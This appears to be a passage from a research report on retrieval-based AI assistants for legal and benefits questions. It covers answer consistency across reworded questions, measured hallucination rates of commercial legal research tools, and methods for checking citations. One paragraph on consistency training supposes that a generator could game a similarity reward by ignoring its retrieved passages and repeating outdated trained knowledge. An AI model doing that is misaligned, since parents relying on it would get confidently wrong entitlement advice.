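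A graph can make answers less stable if it replaces text search. In *Consistent Question Answering via Knowledge Graph Querying*, a student thesis at the University of Gothenburg, Drexler and Helmstad (2025) had language models translate questions into formal database queries. Agreement between answers to paraphrased questions was about 31 percentage points lower than with text-based methods, and accuracy was about 11 points lower. The query has to name the right kind of link exactly, so a small change in the question's wording can make it fail. In the fire-safety system, text search finds the starting points and the graph only adds to them.

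### Asking a question or declining to answer

Better search can't supply a fact that the person has left out. If a parent mentions a pay rise without giving an amount, the assistant could give a conditional answer that states the £100,000 limit, or it could ask, "What do you expect your adjusted net income to be this tax year?" It should explain "adjusted net income", since many people would otherwise give their salary. If the parent could mean either Tax-Free Childcare or the 30 hours, the assistant could ask which one.

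The generator often fails to recognise when a provision it needs is missing. Chae and colleagues wrote 3,395 multiple-choice questions that each required two linked provisions, then supplied only the first. They told the models to choose the option stating that the information was insufficient if the evidence fell short. Four open-weight models chose it between 43% and 54% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 72% of the time. More training on legal text improved two models' answers when they had both provisions but made them worse at recognising that one was missing. These are older models, so newer ones may do better.

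Software outside the generator could check the search by running it with several wordings and comparing the provisions they find. Suppose each wording has a 70% chance of finding the income limit, independently of the others. With three wordings, all three find it 34% of the time, only some find it 63% of the time, and none find it 3% of the time. When only some find it, the system can detect the disagreement and add the missing provision. When none find it, the results agree but the search has still failed. Real rewordings tend to miss the same provisions, so this would probably happen more than 3% of the time.

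Low retrieval overlap alone is a poor reason to decline a question. In the Dell test, the overlap between a question and its rewording was often below 0.1, so a strict threshold would stop the assistant from answering most questions. The system should look instead for conflicts between provisions, such as when one wording retrieves the old £150,000 income threshold and another retrieves the current £100,000 limit. If the dates in force settle the conflict, the system can still answer. If they don't, it should show both provisions or refer the parent to an adviser. When the assistant declines, some people will guess or give up on a claim they are entitled to.

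### Training the generator for consistency

Operators can also leave the search alone and train the generator to cope with different passages. The Capital One and Maryland researchers did this with a method called PS-GRPO (Paraphrased Set Group Relative Policy Optimization). For each training question, they used six paraphrases and had the generator write four answers to each, based on the passages that the paraphrase retrieved. An answer's reward is its average similarity to the answers for the other paraphrases:

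r_ij = (1 / ((n − 1)g)) × Σ_{u≠i} Σ_m sim(o_ij, o_um)

Here o_ij is the jth answer to paraphrase i, n is the number of paraphrases and g is the number of answers to each. Training makes an answer more likely if its reward is above average for that paraphrase, and less likely if it is below. In practice, the researchers compared each answer with only three others to save time, and they measured similarity by counting shared words and short phrases.

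For questions with short known answers, the training added a separate reward for accuracy. For questions that needed longer answers, it used only the similarity reward, with a penalty to keep the generator close to its original behaviour.

They tested the results on Natural Questions, a set of general-knowledge questions, and grouped the questions by how much the passages retrieved for their paraphrases overlapped. A second language model judged whether two answers gave the same information. The table shows the share of answer pairs that agreed when each paraphrase used its own passages.

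| Retrieval overlap | Share of questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 31% | 41.5% | 55.2% |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 45% | 54.0% | 59.8% |
| 0.5 to 1 | 24% | 64.9% | 67.5% |

Agreement rose most in the group whose retrieved passages differed most. Part of that gain came from a general improvement in consistency, because agreement in the group also rose from 67.0% to 74.8% when every paraphrase had identical passages. The gap in agreement between identical and differing passages narrowed from 25.5 percentage points to 19.6, so differing passages still caused much of the disagreement.

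Accuracy on the whole set fell from 61% to 59%, but it rose from 74% to 78% on another set of questions with long answers. The training used eight high-end graphics processors. It also requires access to the generator's internal parameters, which agencies using a commercial model often won't have.

The similarity reward doesn't check whether an answer is true. Suppose the correct answer to the childcare question is no, but the generator answers yes every time for two wordings and gives one yes and one no for a third. The "yes" matches all the answers to the other wordings and the "no" matches none, so training makes the correct "no" less likely. A generator could also become more consistent by ignoring the passages and repeating what it learned in training, which would be dangerous after a rule has changed. The researchers expect the reward to favour correct answers on the whole, because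 a made-up answer is less likely to appear for every wording.

They warn that "consistency is not correctness" and that a consistently wrong system may seem more authoritative than an inconsistent one. They also argue that consistently wrong answers are better than unpredictably wrong ones. That is doubtful for benefits advice, because a parent who gets the same wrong answer twice may budget for the money, whereas conflicting answers would give them a reason to check the official guide.

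## How often do legal research tools cite wrongly?

Companies have sold RAG-based research tools to lawyers since 2023, and outside researchers have tested several of them. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) found in *Hallucination-Free?* that three leading tools gave false or wrongly supported answers to 17% to 33% of questions. The tools search court cases and statutes, not benefits guidance, but they use the same method.

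A citation can be fabricated, meaning that the source or provision does not exist, or misgrounded, meaning that the source is real but does not support the claim. The cases that ChatGPT invented for a New York lawyer's brief were fabricated. Retrieval should make fabrication rarer, because the software can link to documents in its own database, but it does much less to prevent misgrounding. If an assistant told a parent on £101,000 that they would keep Tax-Free Childcare and linked to the official page on the £2 top-up, the link would work but the page would not support the claim.

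### The questions and the tools

Magesh and colleagues tested the tools with 202 questions about American law. They registered the questions publicly on 22 March 2024, before running the test, so they could not choose questions afterwards to make the tools look bad.

| Type of question | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 80 | Practice questions for the bar exam |
| Specific to a place or time | 70 | Whether employers in one group of states must accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult |
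| Factual recall | 30 | Who wrote the opinion in a named case |
| False premise | 22 | A request for a case showing that a pedestrian can steal sunlight from solar panels |

The researchers tested Lexis+ AI, from LexisNexis, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, from Thomson Reuters, which both search cases, statutes and regulations. They also tested Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only articles on legal practice by the company's own lawyers. For comparison, they put the same questions to GPT-4, which had no search and was told to cite cases and avoid hedging. The researchers pasted each question into a new conversation with each legal tool, and finished in May 2024.

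### Accurate, incomplete or hallucinated?

The researchers marked each answer as correct, incorrect or a refusal, then checked the citations in the correct ones. They called an answer accurate if it was correct and its citations supported it, and incomplete if it was a refusal or a correct answer without citations. They called an answer hallucinated if it was incorrect, or if it was correct but misgrounded, meaning that its citations did not support it.

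For example, the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. An answer that says so and cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 decision on that right, is accurate. The same answer with no citation is incomplete. An answer that instead cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, counts as hallucinated even though its statement about the right is true.

The hallucination rate therefore includes incorrect answers, whatever they cite, as well as misgrounded ones, so it is not quite a rate of wrong citations. The researchers also required the cited source to be the law that applies. Computer scientists often call an answer grounded if it matches the retrieved text. An assistant that correctly quoted the old £150,000 childcare limit could pass that test, but Magesh and colleagues would mark its answer as hallucinated.

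They marked leniently in one respect, counting an accurate answer as correct even if it did not fully address the question. An answer that explained an entitlement but left out an exception might therefore have been marked correct.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

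GPT-4 without retrieval hallucinated on about 43% of the questions. With 202 questions, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way for a rate of 17%, and six or seven for 33%. The marking was fairly reliable. A fourth assessor re-marked 48 of the answers without seeing the first marks and agreed with 85.4% of them.

Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's 17% hallucination rate largely because it left so many questions without a full answer. With incomplete answers excluded, its rate was about 45%, compared with 44% for Westlaw's tool and 21% for Lexis+ AI. Direct answers from the two Thomson Reuters tools were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

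Westlaw's tool also wrote longer answers, averaging 350 words to Lexis+ AI's 219, and one false statement made a whole answer count as hallucinated. If Lexis+ AI had written answers as long as Westlaw's and kept its own error rate per word, its hallucination rate would have risen from 21% to about 31%. Length may therefore explain a little under half of the gap between the two tools.

### How the search led to errors

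The tools list the documents they retrieve, so the researchers could compare those documents with the answers. They asked Lexis+ AI to define the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns people who make a mistake of fact while doing something morally wrong. The tool relied on a source that defined "moral turpitude", an unrelated legal term that sounds similar.

In another example, a bar exam question asked whether a court should dismiss a claim against an airline over a death in a plane crash. Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, but the answer depended on the law of negligence. The tool would have had to identify that issue before searching. Zheng and colleagues found that identifying the legal issue first improved search on bar exam questions, while simpler wording did not.

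Tools that search by similarity can also return a real source for something that doesn't exist. When asked about notable opinions by the fictional "Judge Luther A. Wilgarten", Lexis+ AI named a real case decided by another judge. The researchers suggest that the query's embedding was close to that of the court's order because the roughly 900-word order used the word "judge" nine times and the plaintiff was called William Luther.

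Magesh and colleagues sorted the causes of hallucinated answers into four groups. The columns add up to more than 100% because an answer could have more than one cause.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed to find the most relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Used a source that did not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Made an error in reasoning | 28% | 61% | 49% |
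| Agreed with a user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

These are shares of each tool's hallucinated answers, so to compare the tools we multiply them by each tool's hallucination rate. Failure to find the best sources contributed to hallucinations in about 8% of all Lexis+ AI answers (47% of 17%) and about 7% of Westlaw's (20% of 33%). Reasoning errors contributed to hallucinations in about 5% of Lexis+ AI's answers and 20% of Westlaw's. By this estimate, the two tools' searches caused errors about equally often, and most of the difference in their hallucination rates came from how the generators used the documents. The estimate is rough because the researchers could not see which passages each generator had received.

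One of Westlaw's errors shows how a generator can misstate a relevant case. The tool cited *Robers v. United States* for the rule that a lender who receives the property securing a fraudulent loan has recovered part of the loan money. The Supreme Court held the opposite. A lawyer who checked only that the case existed and was on the right subject would have missed the error.

Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. The researchers suspect that the software added citations after writing the answer and left out any case that Westlaw had flagged as bad law. If so, a feature meant to prevent bad citations left the claims that most needed checking without a citation.

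### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study, released in May 2024, did not include Westlaw AI-Assisted Research. Lerner, a reporter for Law360 Pulse, wrote that Thomson Reuters objected to the study's use of Ask Practical Law AI, while the researchers said the company had refused them access to the Westlaw tool. Thomson Reuters later provided access, and the researchers added the tool, which had the highest hallucination rate of the three.

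LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) made a related criticism of the Stanford study's first version, which quoted Mike Dahn, a Thomson Reuters executive, as saying that RAG reduces hallucinations "to nearly zero". Dahn was describing the product the researchers had not yet tested. The journal version links the remark to the right product.

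LexisNexis said that the researchers had not contacted it and that its own data suggested a much lower rate, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024). In *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, the company promised "not perfection" but that all linked citations would be "hallucination-free". That promise makes sense only if hallucination means fabrication, because a link to a real judgment can still be misgrounded, as in the Wilgarten answer.

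Thomson Reuters replied that its tool was about 90% accurate in internal tests. Two lawyers had graded each answer to hundreds of real research questions, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. The company suggested that the study had used types of question its customers rarely or never ask. In the later post *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, Dahn (2024) argued for the word "errors" because people often take "hallucination" to mean only fabrication.

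The company's 90% and the study's 42% could both be right, because they come from different questions and standards. Magesh and colleagues deliberately made their questions difficult and say their rates do not estimate how often the tools fail in ordinary use. But outsiders cannot check the company's figure without its questions and answers, whereas the researchers have released half of theirs and kept the rest for future tests. Difficult questions also matter more for entitlements than an average suggests, because the people who most need advice often have an unusual pension, move or change of income.

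### How have newer tools done?

The 2024 rates describe products that have since changed. LexisNexis released a second version of Lexis+ AI soon after the test. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), an article by a lawyer, advises caution about applying the results to newer products, such as LexisNexis's Protégé and Westlaw's CoCounsel. It also describes *U.S. v. Farris*, in which a federal appeals court criticised a lawyer in April 2026 over a brief that his staff had prepared with CoCounsel. The brief cited real authorities but still contained false quotations and misleading arguments. A single case can't show how often this happens.

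The largest recent comparison of AI tools with lawyers is *VLAIR* (2025), by Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems. Law firms supplied 200 questions on American law with model answers, and Vals AI later discarded one question because of an error. In July 2025, it put the questions to ChatGPT and three legal research tools, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Lawyers answered the same questions without generative AI. At least two assessors marked each answer without knowing who or what had written it. The score combined accuracy (50%), quality of sources (40%) and presentation (10%).

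The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, the legal tools scored 78% to 81% and ChatGPT scored 80%. The legal tools scored an average of six points higher than ChatGPT on sources.

Assessors gave each answer up to three marks for accuracy, so a score of 80% means an average of 2.4 marks, not that 80% of the answers were right. An answer with the right conclusion but serious errors still earned one mark. An answer could earn one of the three marks for sources even if it included citations that did not support it. The report gives only averages for these marks, so we can't tell how many answers contained a misgrounded citation or compare the results directly with the 17% and 33% from 2024.

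The results also don't cover the market leaders, as Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes. Vals AI lets vendors withdraw before publication, and according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025), at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. If vendors with poor results are more likely to withdraw, the published scores will be too favourable.

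Vals AI also made the search easier by specifying where to look. One question ended with "Search California primary law to answer this question." It asked whether a buyer could cancel a deal or claim triple damages if a "sponsor" had sold through an unlicensed "broker". The lawyers recognised both terms as securities terms and scored 100%. The AI products scored between 3% and 80%, because they treated it as a real estate question or failed to find the right provisions.

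Questions involving the law of several places were also harder. Average scores on those 14 questions were 14 points lower than on the rest, although ChatGPT's score was no lower.

### What if the generator gets the right documents?

Commercial tools don't let researchers replace the search and keep everything else the same. *CanLegalRAGBench* could come close to this because it used systems built for the study. A language model wrote 532 questions based on real Canadian cases, in the style of either a lawyer or a member of the public. Law students and a paralegal then wrote the reference answers.

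Each generator answered the questions twice, first with passages only from the documents that the experts had marked as correct, and then with whatever the search had found. The researchers split each answer into claims and had another language model check them against both the reference answer and the passages.

| Generator | Passages from | Claims that the reference answer supports | Claims that the passages support |
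|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Correct documents | 58.1% | 78.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Search | 43.3% | 76.6% |
| Gemma 4 | Correct documents | 62.8% | 79.8% |
| Gemma 4 | Search | 49.1% | 74.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 | Correct documents | 57.9% | 74.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 | Search | 42.0% | 71.0% |

With the search results, agreement with the expert's answer fell by 14 to 16 percentage points, while agreement with the passages fell by only 2 to 5. The generators still followed the passages they received almost as closely, but those passages led them to a different answer. A reader who checked such an answer only against its own sources would often find nothing wrong.

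One question came from someone whose former partner kept entering their home, even after the police became involved. Two of the searches returned a passage on a similar subject, but it was about police entering a suspect's home during a murder investigation.

Part of the fall of 14 to 16 points may be harmless. Several cases can support the same legal point, and when experts reviewed the search results for 30 questions, they found that some of the documents counted as wrong were relevant. Answers also lose points for true details that the expert left out, which helps explain why scores were low even with the correct documents. The two set-ups chose passages slightly differently, so the comparison does not perfectly isolate the effect of the search.

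Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law*, found a similar pattern in legislation. Their test set, ClaimRAG-LAW, has 149 English questions about the GDPR and 168 French questions about Luxembourg's civil code. GPT-4 wrote the questions (55 for citizens, 106 for public officials and 156 for legal experts), and a legal expert checked them. The researchers used software to extract 968 claims from a sample of answers, and the expert judged 838 of them correct.

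Each of the eight systems paired one of two search methods with one of four generators, and each ran once. The table shows where the claims came from when GPT-5 answered the GDPR questions using BM25, the keyword method.

| Claims in the answers | Share |
|---|---|
| Matched the reference answer | 49.6% |
| Did not match it, but a relevant passage supported them | 47.5% |
| Did not match it, but an irrelevant passage supported them | 1.4% |
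| Had no support in the reference answer or the passages | 1.5% |

Das and colleagues count only the last row as hallucination. By that definition, hallucination rates ranged from 1.2% to 17.9% across all systems and both languages. Magesh and colleagues would also count false claims from the second and third rows, so a vendor using the narrower definition could report a very low hallucination rate for a tool that often applies the wrong part of a real document. Some of the 47.5% will be true details that the reference answer left out, but the table doesn't show how many.

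The comparison between languages is less reliable. For the French questions, BM25 found about 65% of the required information in the runs with two of the generators, but about 91% with the other two. The search happens before the generator writes anything, so these figures should be almost the same. Das and colleagues conclude that BM25 beats embedding search in both languages, but embedding search found about 80% in French, more than BM25 found in half of the runs. The scores also depend on software that recognised only one of the seven contradictions the expert found in the English claims, and eight of the 24 in the French ones. The main results do not compare the three kinds of user, so they don't show whether citizens got worse answers than lawyers.

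### Would the same question get the same citation twice?

We can't tell from an error rate alone how often a tool will get the same question right on one attempt and wrong on another. Suppose a tool gets 17% of questions wrong. It might fail on the same 17% every time, in which case asking again would never change a right answer into a wrong one. Or it might have an independent 17% chance of failing on each attempt at any question, in which case one of two attempts would be right and the other wrong 28% of the time (2 × 0.17 × 0.83).

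Most tools will be somewhere between these extremes. If p is the average chance of an error, v is the variance of that chance between questions, and the two attempts are independent, then

share of questions with one right and one wrong answer = 2 × (p(1 − p) − v)

A study that asks each question once can estimate a tool's error rate, p, but not v, the share of repeated questions for which one answer is right and the other wrong. If the error rate is 33%, v could be anywhere from zero to 44%. Even v leaves out some differences that matter to users, because two correct answers can cite different sources and two incorrect answers can give different advice.

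None of these four studies measures consistency, although two collected material that could help. Vals AI submitted every question to each product at least three times "to reduce output variance", but its report does not show how much the answers differed. *CanLegalRAGBench* includes eight variations of each starting question, four of which keep the facts the same and change the focus or the person asking. A robust system should find the same cases for all four. The answers may still need to differ, since one variation turns a tenant's question about a landlord entering without notice into the landlord's own question.

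In the *CanLegalRAGBench* results, average agreement with the reference answers differed by only two or three percentage points between questions in the style of lawyers and questions in the style of the public. Many individual answers can still change when the averages are similar, as in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues.

Magesh and colleagues noticed that the tools' responses, particularly Lexis+ AI's, changed during the study, and they warn that the same question may get a different answer each time. The vendors had not disclosed how many passages the tools retrieved or what similarity score a passage had to reach, so an outsider who saw two different citations could not easily tell whether the search or the generator caused the difference.

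## Does requiring citations fix the problem?

Requiring citations can stop an assistant from inventing provisions, but it doesn't ensure that the search finds the right one. In a small test on Ontario tenancy law, the best system cited only real provisions but earned less than half the marks for citing the correct ones.

The weakest requirement is that an answer cite something, and a model can meet it by making up a source. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) asked eight versions of ChatGPT to draft legal documents like the court filings in which judges had found invented citations. They counted a citation as fabricated if the case did not exist or its name did not match its reference. The fabrication rate fell from about 25% for early models to 1.23% for a version from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, the newest they tested.

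A stricter requirement is that every cited provision be on an approved list, such as all the sections of an Act. Software can check this by looking up the section number. This check would reject an invented regulation but accept a misgrounded citation, such as the earlier link to the page on the £2 top-up.

The strictest requirement is that the cited provision must support the claim and govern the person's case. The page on the top-up would fail this requirement, because the £100,000 limit decides the case. Checking this requires reading the provision and knowing the person's circumstances, so it is much harder to automate.

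### A test on Ontario tenancy law

In *Train, Retrieve, or Both?*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) tested whether a small language model could cite the right section of Ontario's Residential Tenancies Act or its main regulation. They split the two into 358 passages, one for each provision. They used 27 real questions from tenancy-law websites that named the relevant section, though nobody had yet independently verified the answers.

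The study compared four set-ups: the model alone, the model after extra training on artificial questions and citations, the model with hybrid search, and the trained model with hybrid search. In the set-ups with search, the model had to choose its citations from the retrieved passages. A citation earned full marks if it gave the right section and subsection, and half marks if only the section was right.

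| Set-up | Passages retrieved | Governing section among them | Citation score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | None | – | 0.00 |
| Extra training | None | – | 0.148 |
| Search | 5 | 81.5% | 0.44 |
| Search | 10 | 88.9% | 0.37 |
| Extra training and search | 5 | 81.5% | 0.333 |
| Extra training and search | 10 | 88.9% | 0.481 |

Without search, 81% of the model's citations were to provisions that did not exist, and extra training reduced this to 14.8%. With search, the figure was zero. Asaria and colleagues point out that their design largely guarantees this result, because the search retrieves passages from the same list they used to check whether a citation was real.

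The guarantee depends on how well it is enforced. A version trained on more examples scored 0.444, which suggests that it had search, but it still fabricated 3.7% of its citations. Operators should therefore use software to reject any citation that is not among the retrieved passages, rather than rely on instructing the model.

For three of the 27 questions, the ten passages did not include the governing section, and the model cited a real section on a related subject instead. It could have declined to answer, but generators often fail to detect that a provision is missing, as Chae and colleagues found with fire-safety rules.

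The best system's score of 0.481 is 13 marks out of 27, so it lost 14. The three failed searches account for only three of those, although the paper calls them the main source of error. The system lost the other 11 or so on questions for which it had the right section, either by choosing another section or by leaving out the subsection.

It is easy to cite the wrong section. As an example of the task, the paper pairs section 26(1) of the Act with a question about how much notice a landlord must give before entering. That section covers entry without written notice, for instance in an emergency. The usual rule, 24 hours' written notice, is in section 27.

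Retrieving ten passages instead of five lowered the untrained model's score from 0.44 to 0.37, even though the ten included the governing section more often. The extra passages may have distracted it. The trained model improved with ten passages, possibly because training had taught it to ignore irrelevant ones. Asaria and colleagues also tried a larger embedding model with a reranker. With that setup, both models scored 0.37, and the search found the governing section slightly less often.

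The sample is far too small to settle these comparisons. With 27 questions, each is worth 0.037, so the drop from 0.44 to 0.37 amounts to two questions, and the trained model's lead over the best untrained result amounts to one. The researchers ran each set-up once and chose the best one using the same 27 questions, which tends to exaggerate its score. On 150 artificial questions covering more of the Act, it scored 0.327. Only the difference between the set-ups with search and those without is large enough to trust.

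### Real citations that change with the wording

Citing only from retrieved text replaces invented citations with real ones, some of which are wrong. The retrieved passages still depend on how the question is worded, so the citations can too. The two parents in the pay-rise example could each see a genuine citation and still get conflicting advice. Asaria and colleagues did not test reworded questions, so their study doesn't show how often this happens.

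Requiring citations may also make a wrong answer more convincing. A careful reader can catch a made-up section number by searching for it, but a link to a real page on the right subject looks like good evidence even if it doesn't support the answer.

Citations do make inconsistency easier to detect. Comparing two paragraphs of advice takes judgement, but software can compare two section numbers. An agency could submit several wordings of each test question and investigate whenever the cited provisions differ. Some differences will be harmless, because a guide and a regulation can state the same rule. The check will also miss cases where every answer cites the same wrong provision.

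### What if the approved list is incomplete?

An existence check can reject a real provision if the list it uses omits that provision. Ovcharov (2026), in *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, measured the size of this effect in Ukrainian law. Four commercial models each answered 100 legal questions, and software checked every article they cited against a list compiled from court decisions. A provision was on the list only if the software had collected a decision that cited it.

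Ovcharov checked the same 400 answers against two versions of the list. The first contained about 22,000 provisions, and the second, compiled later from many more decisions, contained about 317,000. The share of citations that appeared fabricated ranged from 15% to 21% across the four models with the first list, and from 0.1% to 1.1% with the second. The models' ranking also changed, but the differences between them were too small to be statistically reliable with either list.

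A simple formula explains most of the difference. Suppose courts have cited a provision k times and the software collects each of those citations with probability p. The chance that the provision appears on the list is

1 − (1 − p)^k

The first list drew on about 0.14% as many citations as the second. At that rate, a provision that courts had cited 1,000 times would have about a 76% chance of appearing, and one cited 100 times only a 13% chance. The check therefore measured how often courts cite a provision. Ovcharov predicted the four models' scores on the first list to within 0.018 on average by assuming that the software collected citations at random.

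Ovcharov then looked up the rejected citations in a separate register of legislation. Checking against the first list had rejected 54 different citations from a fifth system, which used retrieval, and all of them were real. In one answer, this check rejected six consecutive articles of the Customs Code on liability for customs offences, the subject of the question. An earlier version of the paper presented the high rates as evidence of fabrication, but Ovcharov now withdraws that interpretation.

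Only four of 1,108 different citations failed the check against the second list. Two were fabricated, including one to Article 393 of a Housing Code that ends at Article 193. The third was to a real article that none of the collected decisions had cited. The fourth may have been to a repealed article, but Ovcharov could not confirm this from the register.

An agency should have less trouble, because it can build its list from the legislation itself. The list still needs dates to distinguish repealed sections from invented ones. It should also be part of the pinned corpus. Ovcharov could not repeat the first test because routine maintenance had overwritten the old list within ten weeks.

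Checking citations against a complete list of articles turns up few that don't exist. Nearly all of the citations in Ovcharov's test passed, even though the four models worked without retrieval. The check could not show whether the cited articles supported the answers.

### Can software check what a source says?

Liu and colleagues tested whether language models could find errors in legal citations. They took 1,000 excerpts from briefs filed in American federal appeal courts between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers were using chatbots, and put errors into half of them. They also added 300 statements generated by language models about what a court had decided, most of them wrong. About a quarter of the 4,499 citations in the full set contained an error.

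The models could search the web and CourtListener, a free collection of American court opinions. The table shows the share of errors that two systems found in the 390 excerpts reserved for testing. One was GPT-5, running in software the researchers had adapted for the task, with up to 30 steps per excerpt. The other was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Opus 4.8. Newer models have since replaced both.

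| Error | GPT-5 | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | 100.0% | 93.5% |
| The name and the reference belong to different cases | 100.0% | 83.8% |
| The page number is wrong | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| The quotation is inaccurate | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| The case does not support the claim | 83.2% | 66.4% |

The top row probably makes the systems look better than they are. The researchers created citations to non-existent cases by combining made-up names for series of law reports with random volume and page numbers. A convincing fake citation to a real series could be harder to spot.

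Overall, GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, up from 58.2% without the search tools, but only 40.8% of its warnings were correct. Claude Code found only 62.8% of the errors, but 76.1% of its warnings were correct. In ordinary documents, where fewer citations are wrong, a larger share of the warnings would be false.

Some false alarms arose because the free collection was incomplete. The test included 132 correct citations that CourtListener could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked 65.9% of them as errors, GPT-5 25.0% and Claude Code 10.9%. When a search failed, GPT-5 often looked for other evidence, such as another court document that cited the same case.

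The low scores for page numbers have a similar cause. For many cases, only the commercial databases Westlaw and LexisNexis have the official page numbers. Liu and colleagues point out that people without lawyers usually can't afford these databases, and they contrast the United States with Canada, where the free national service CanLII publishes judgments from all courts. A benefits assistant that cites legislation and guidance avoids most of this problem if the government publishes both for free.

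Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, made the task simpler by giving seven models the full text of the cited decision. A language model wrote short claims about 85 decisions of New York's highest court and then altered many of the claims, which produced 3,396 in total. The seven models had to say whether the decision supported each claim, contradicted it, or did not mention something the claim had added.

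Their accuracy ranged from 81% to 97%. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, but the test may have favoured it because it had also extracted the real examples on which the researchers modelled the claims.

The models were better at detecting contradictions than at noticing that support was missing. On average, they accepted 4.3% of the claims that the decision contradicted as supported, but 15.4% of the claims it did not mention. One weak model, Llama 3.3 70B, accepted nearly half of the unmentioned claims. Without it, the average for those claims would be about 10%, still more than twice the rate for contradicted ones.

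Errors are harder to catch when the search has missed the relevant rule. Suppose an assistant tells a parent on £101,000 that they will keep the top-up. If the retrieved passages include the £100,000 limit, a checker will probably notice that they contradict the answer. If the passages omit the limit, the checker has to notice that they don't support the answer, even though nothing in them contradicts it.

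The models also relied on outside knowledge. One claim said a case was about leaving the scene of an accident that injured someone. The decision gave only the section number of the traffic law, but most models accepted the claim because that is what the section covers. The description was accurate, so this mistake would do little harm. But after a benefit rate changes, a checker could approve last year's figure because that figure was in its training data.

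Even an imperfect check could be useful. Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 cited claims, 50 of which go beyond what their sources say. At the average rates in this test, a checker would stop 42 of those 50 and wrongly stop 21 of the 950 supported ones. Unsupported claims would fall from 5% to about 0.8% of the claims that reach users. Real answers may be harder to check than claims written for a test.

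Demir and Canbaz suggest combining several models, because at least one of the seven was right on all but eight claims. A simple majority vote might not help much. At least four models were wrong on 4.65% of the claims, so the majority was right about 95% of the time, slightly less often than the best model alone.

Checking each claim separately also misses omissions. An answer whose sentences are all true and well sourced could pass every check and still mislead a parent earning £101,000 by leaving out the £100,000 limit.

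### Is it the right law for this person?

In *Position: Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026) argue that evaluators should ask whether the law entitles an assistant to make its claim. They call this legal warrant. Warrant depends on the claim, the source and the circumstances, including the place, the date, the court or agency involved and the stage of the case. A source must meet all five conditions in the table, which shows how a childcare answer could fail each one.

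| Condition | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| The source exists | The answer cites an invented regulation |
| It supports the claim | The answer cites the £2 top-up page to show that a parent on £101,000 qualifies |
| It applies to the person's situation | The answer cites England's rules on free hours to a parent in Scotland |
| It is current | The answer cites the original regulation 15, with its higher income limit |
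| It has the authority that the answer claims for it | The answer presents HMRC's press release as the legal definition of the income test |

Taranukhin and Shwartz give the example of someone who has lost a federal civil case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. An assistant could accurately quote a real rule that gives 30 days to appeal in ordinary civil cases. But that deadline doesn't apply to this person, because the next part of the same rule gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party.

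They also judge whether the assistant responded suitably. If the answer depends on a fact the assistant lacks, the assistant should ask for that fact or state the condition. A blanket refusal fails when the assistant could safely have given part of the answer.

To try out the idea, Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote three answers to each of six legal questions: one that applied the usual rule, one that refused and one that gave a suitably limited answer. By their marking, all 18 answers used real sources on the right subject, but only seven were suitable responses. They wrote the answers to show this difference, so the result does not measure how often real assistants fail.

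Taranukhin and Shwartz consider several objections. One is that existing tests already cover parts of the problem, such as whether a statute exists or is relevant. They reply that an answer can pass those tests and still apply the wrong date or treat a minor source as binding. Another is that retrieval already solves the problem, but the wrongly supported answers from commercial research tools are good evidence against that.

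Some lawyers will object that the law is too contested for answers to be marked reliably. Taranukhin and Shwartz would record disagreement as part of the answer and penalise an assistant that presents a disputed point as settled. The objection is weaker for benefits, where many questions depend on a published figure and a date, though people can still disagree about others, such as whether a couple live together.

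Cost is a more practical concern. They estimate that a first set of 250 questions would take experts 125 to 250 hours, and admit that difficult questions could take longer. That seems affordable for a national agency. Equivalent questions have the same governing provision, so experts could mark each situation once and testers could reuse the result for every wording. But an agency can't have a lawyer read every live answer, so it would depend on software with the weaknesses described above.

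Taranukhin and Shwartz accept the last objection, that the trial was small and artificial. They say their case would be weaker if judging warrant rarely changed how real systems compared. Nobody has yet run that comparison at scale, so the argument is persuasive but largely untested.

### Do people check the links?

A citation lets people check an answer, find details the assistant left out and get wording they can quote in a complaint or appeal. People get most of these benefits only if they open the link, and the available studies suggest that many don't.

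*User First Intelligence* (2026) reports a 2025 finding by Chapekis and Lieb that in 1% of visits to search pages with an AI summary, people clicked a link in the summary. Many web searches are trivial, so people may take more care over a benefit worth £2,000 a year. But *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered questions with a model's help, and 189 of them never opened a source. Only 45 opened one in each of the four tasks that provided sources.

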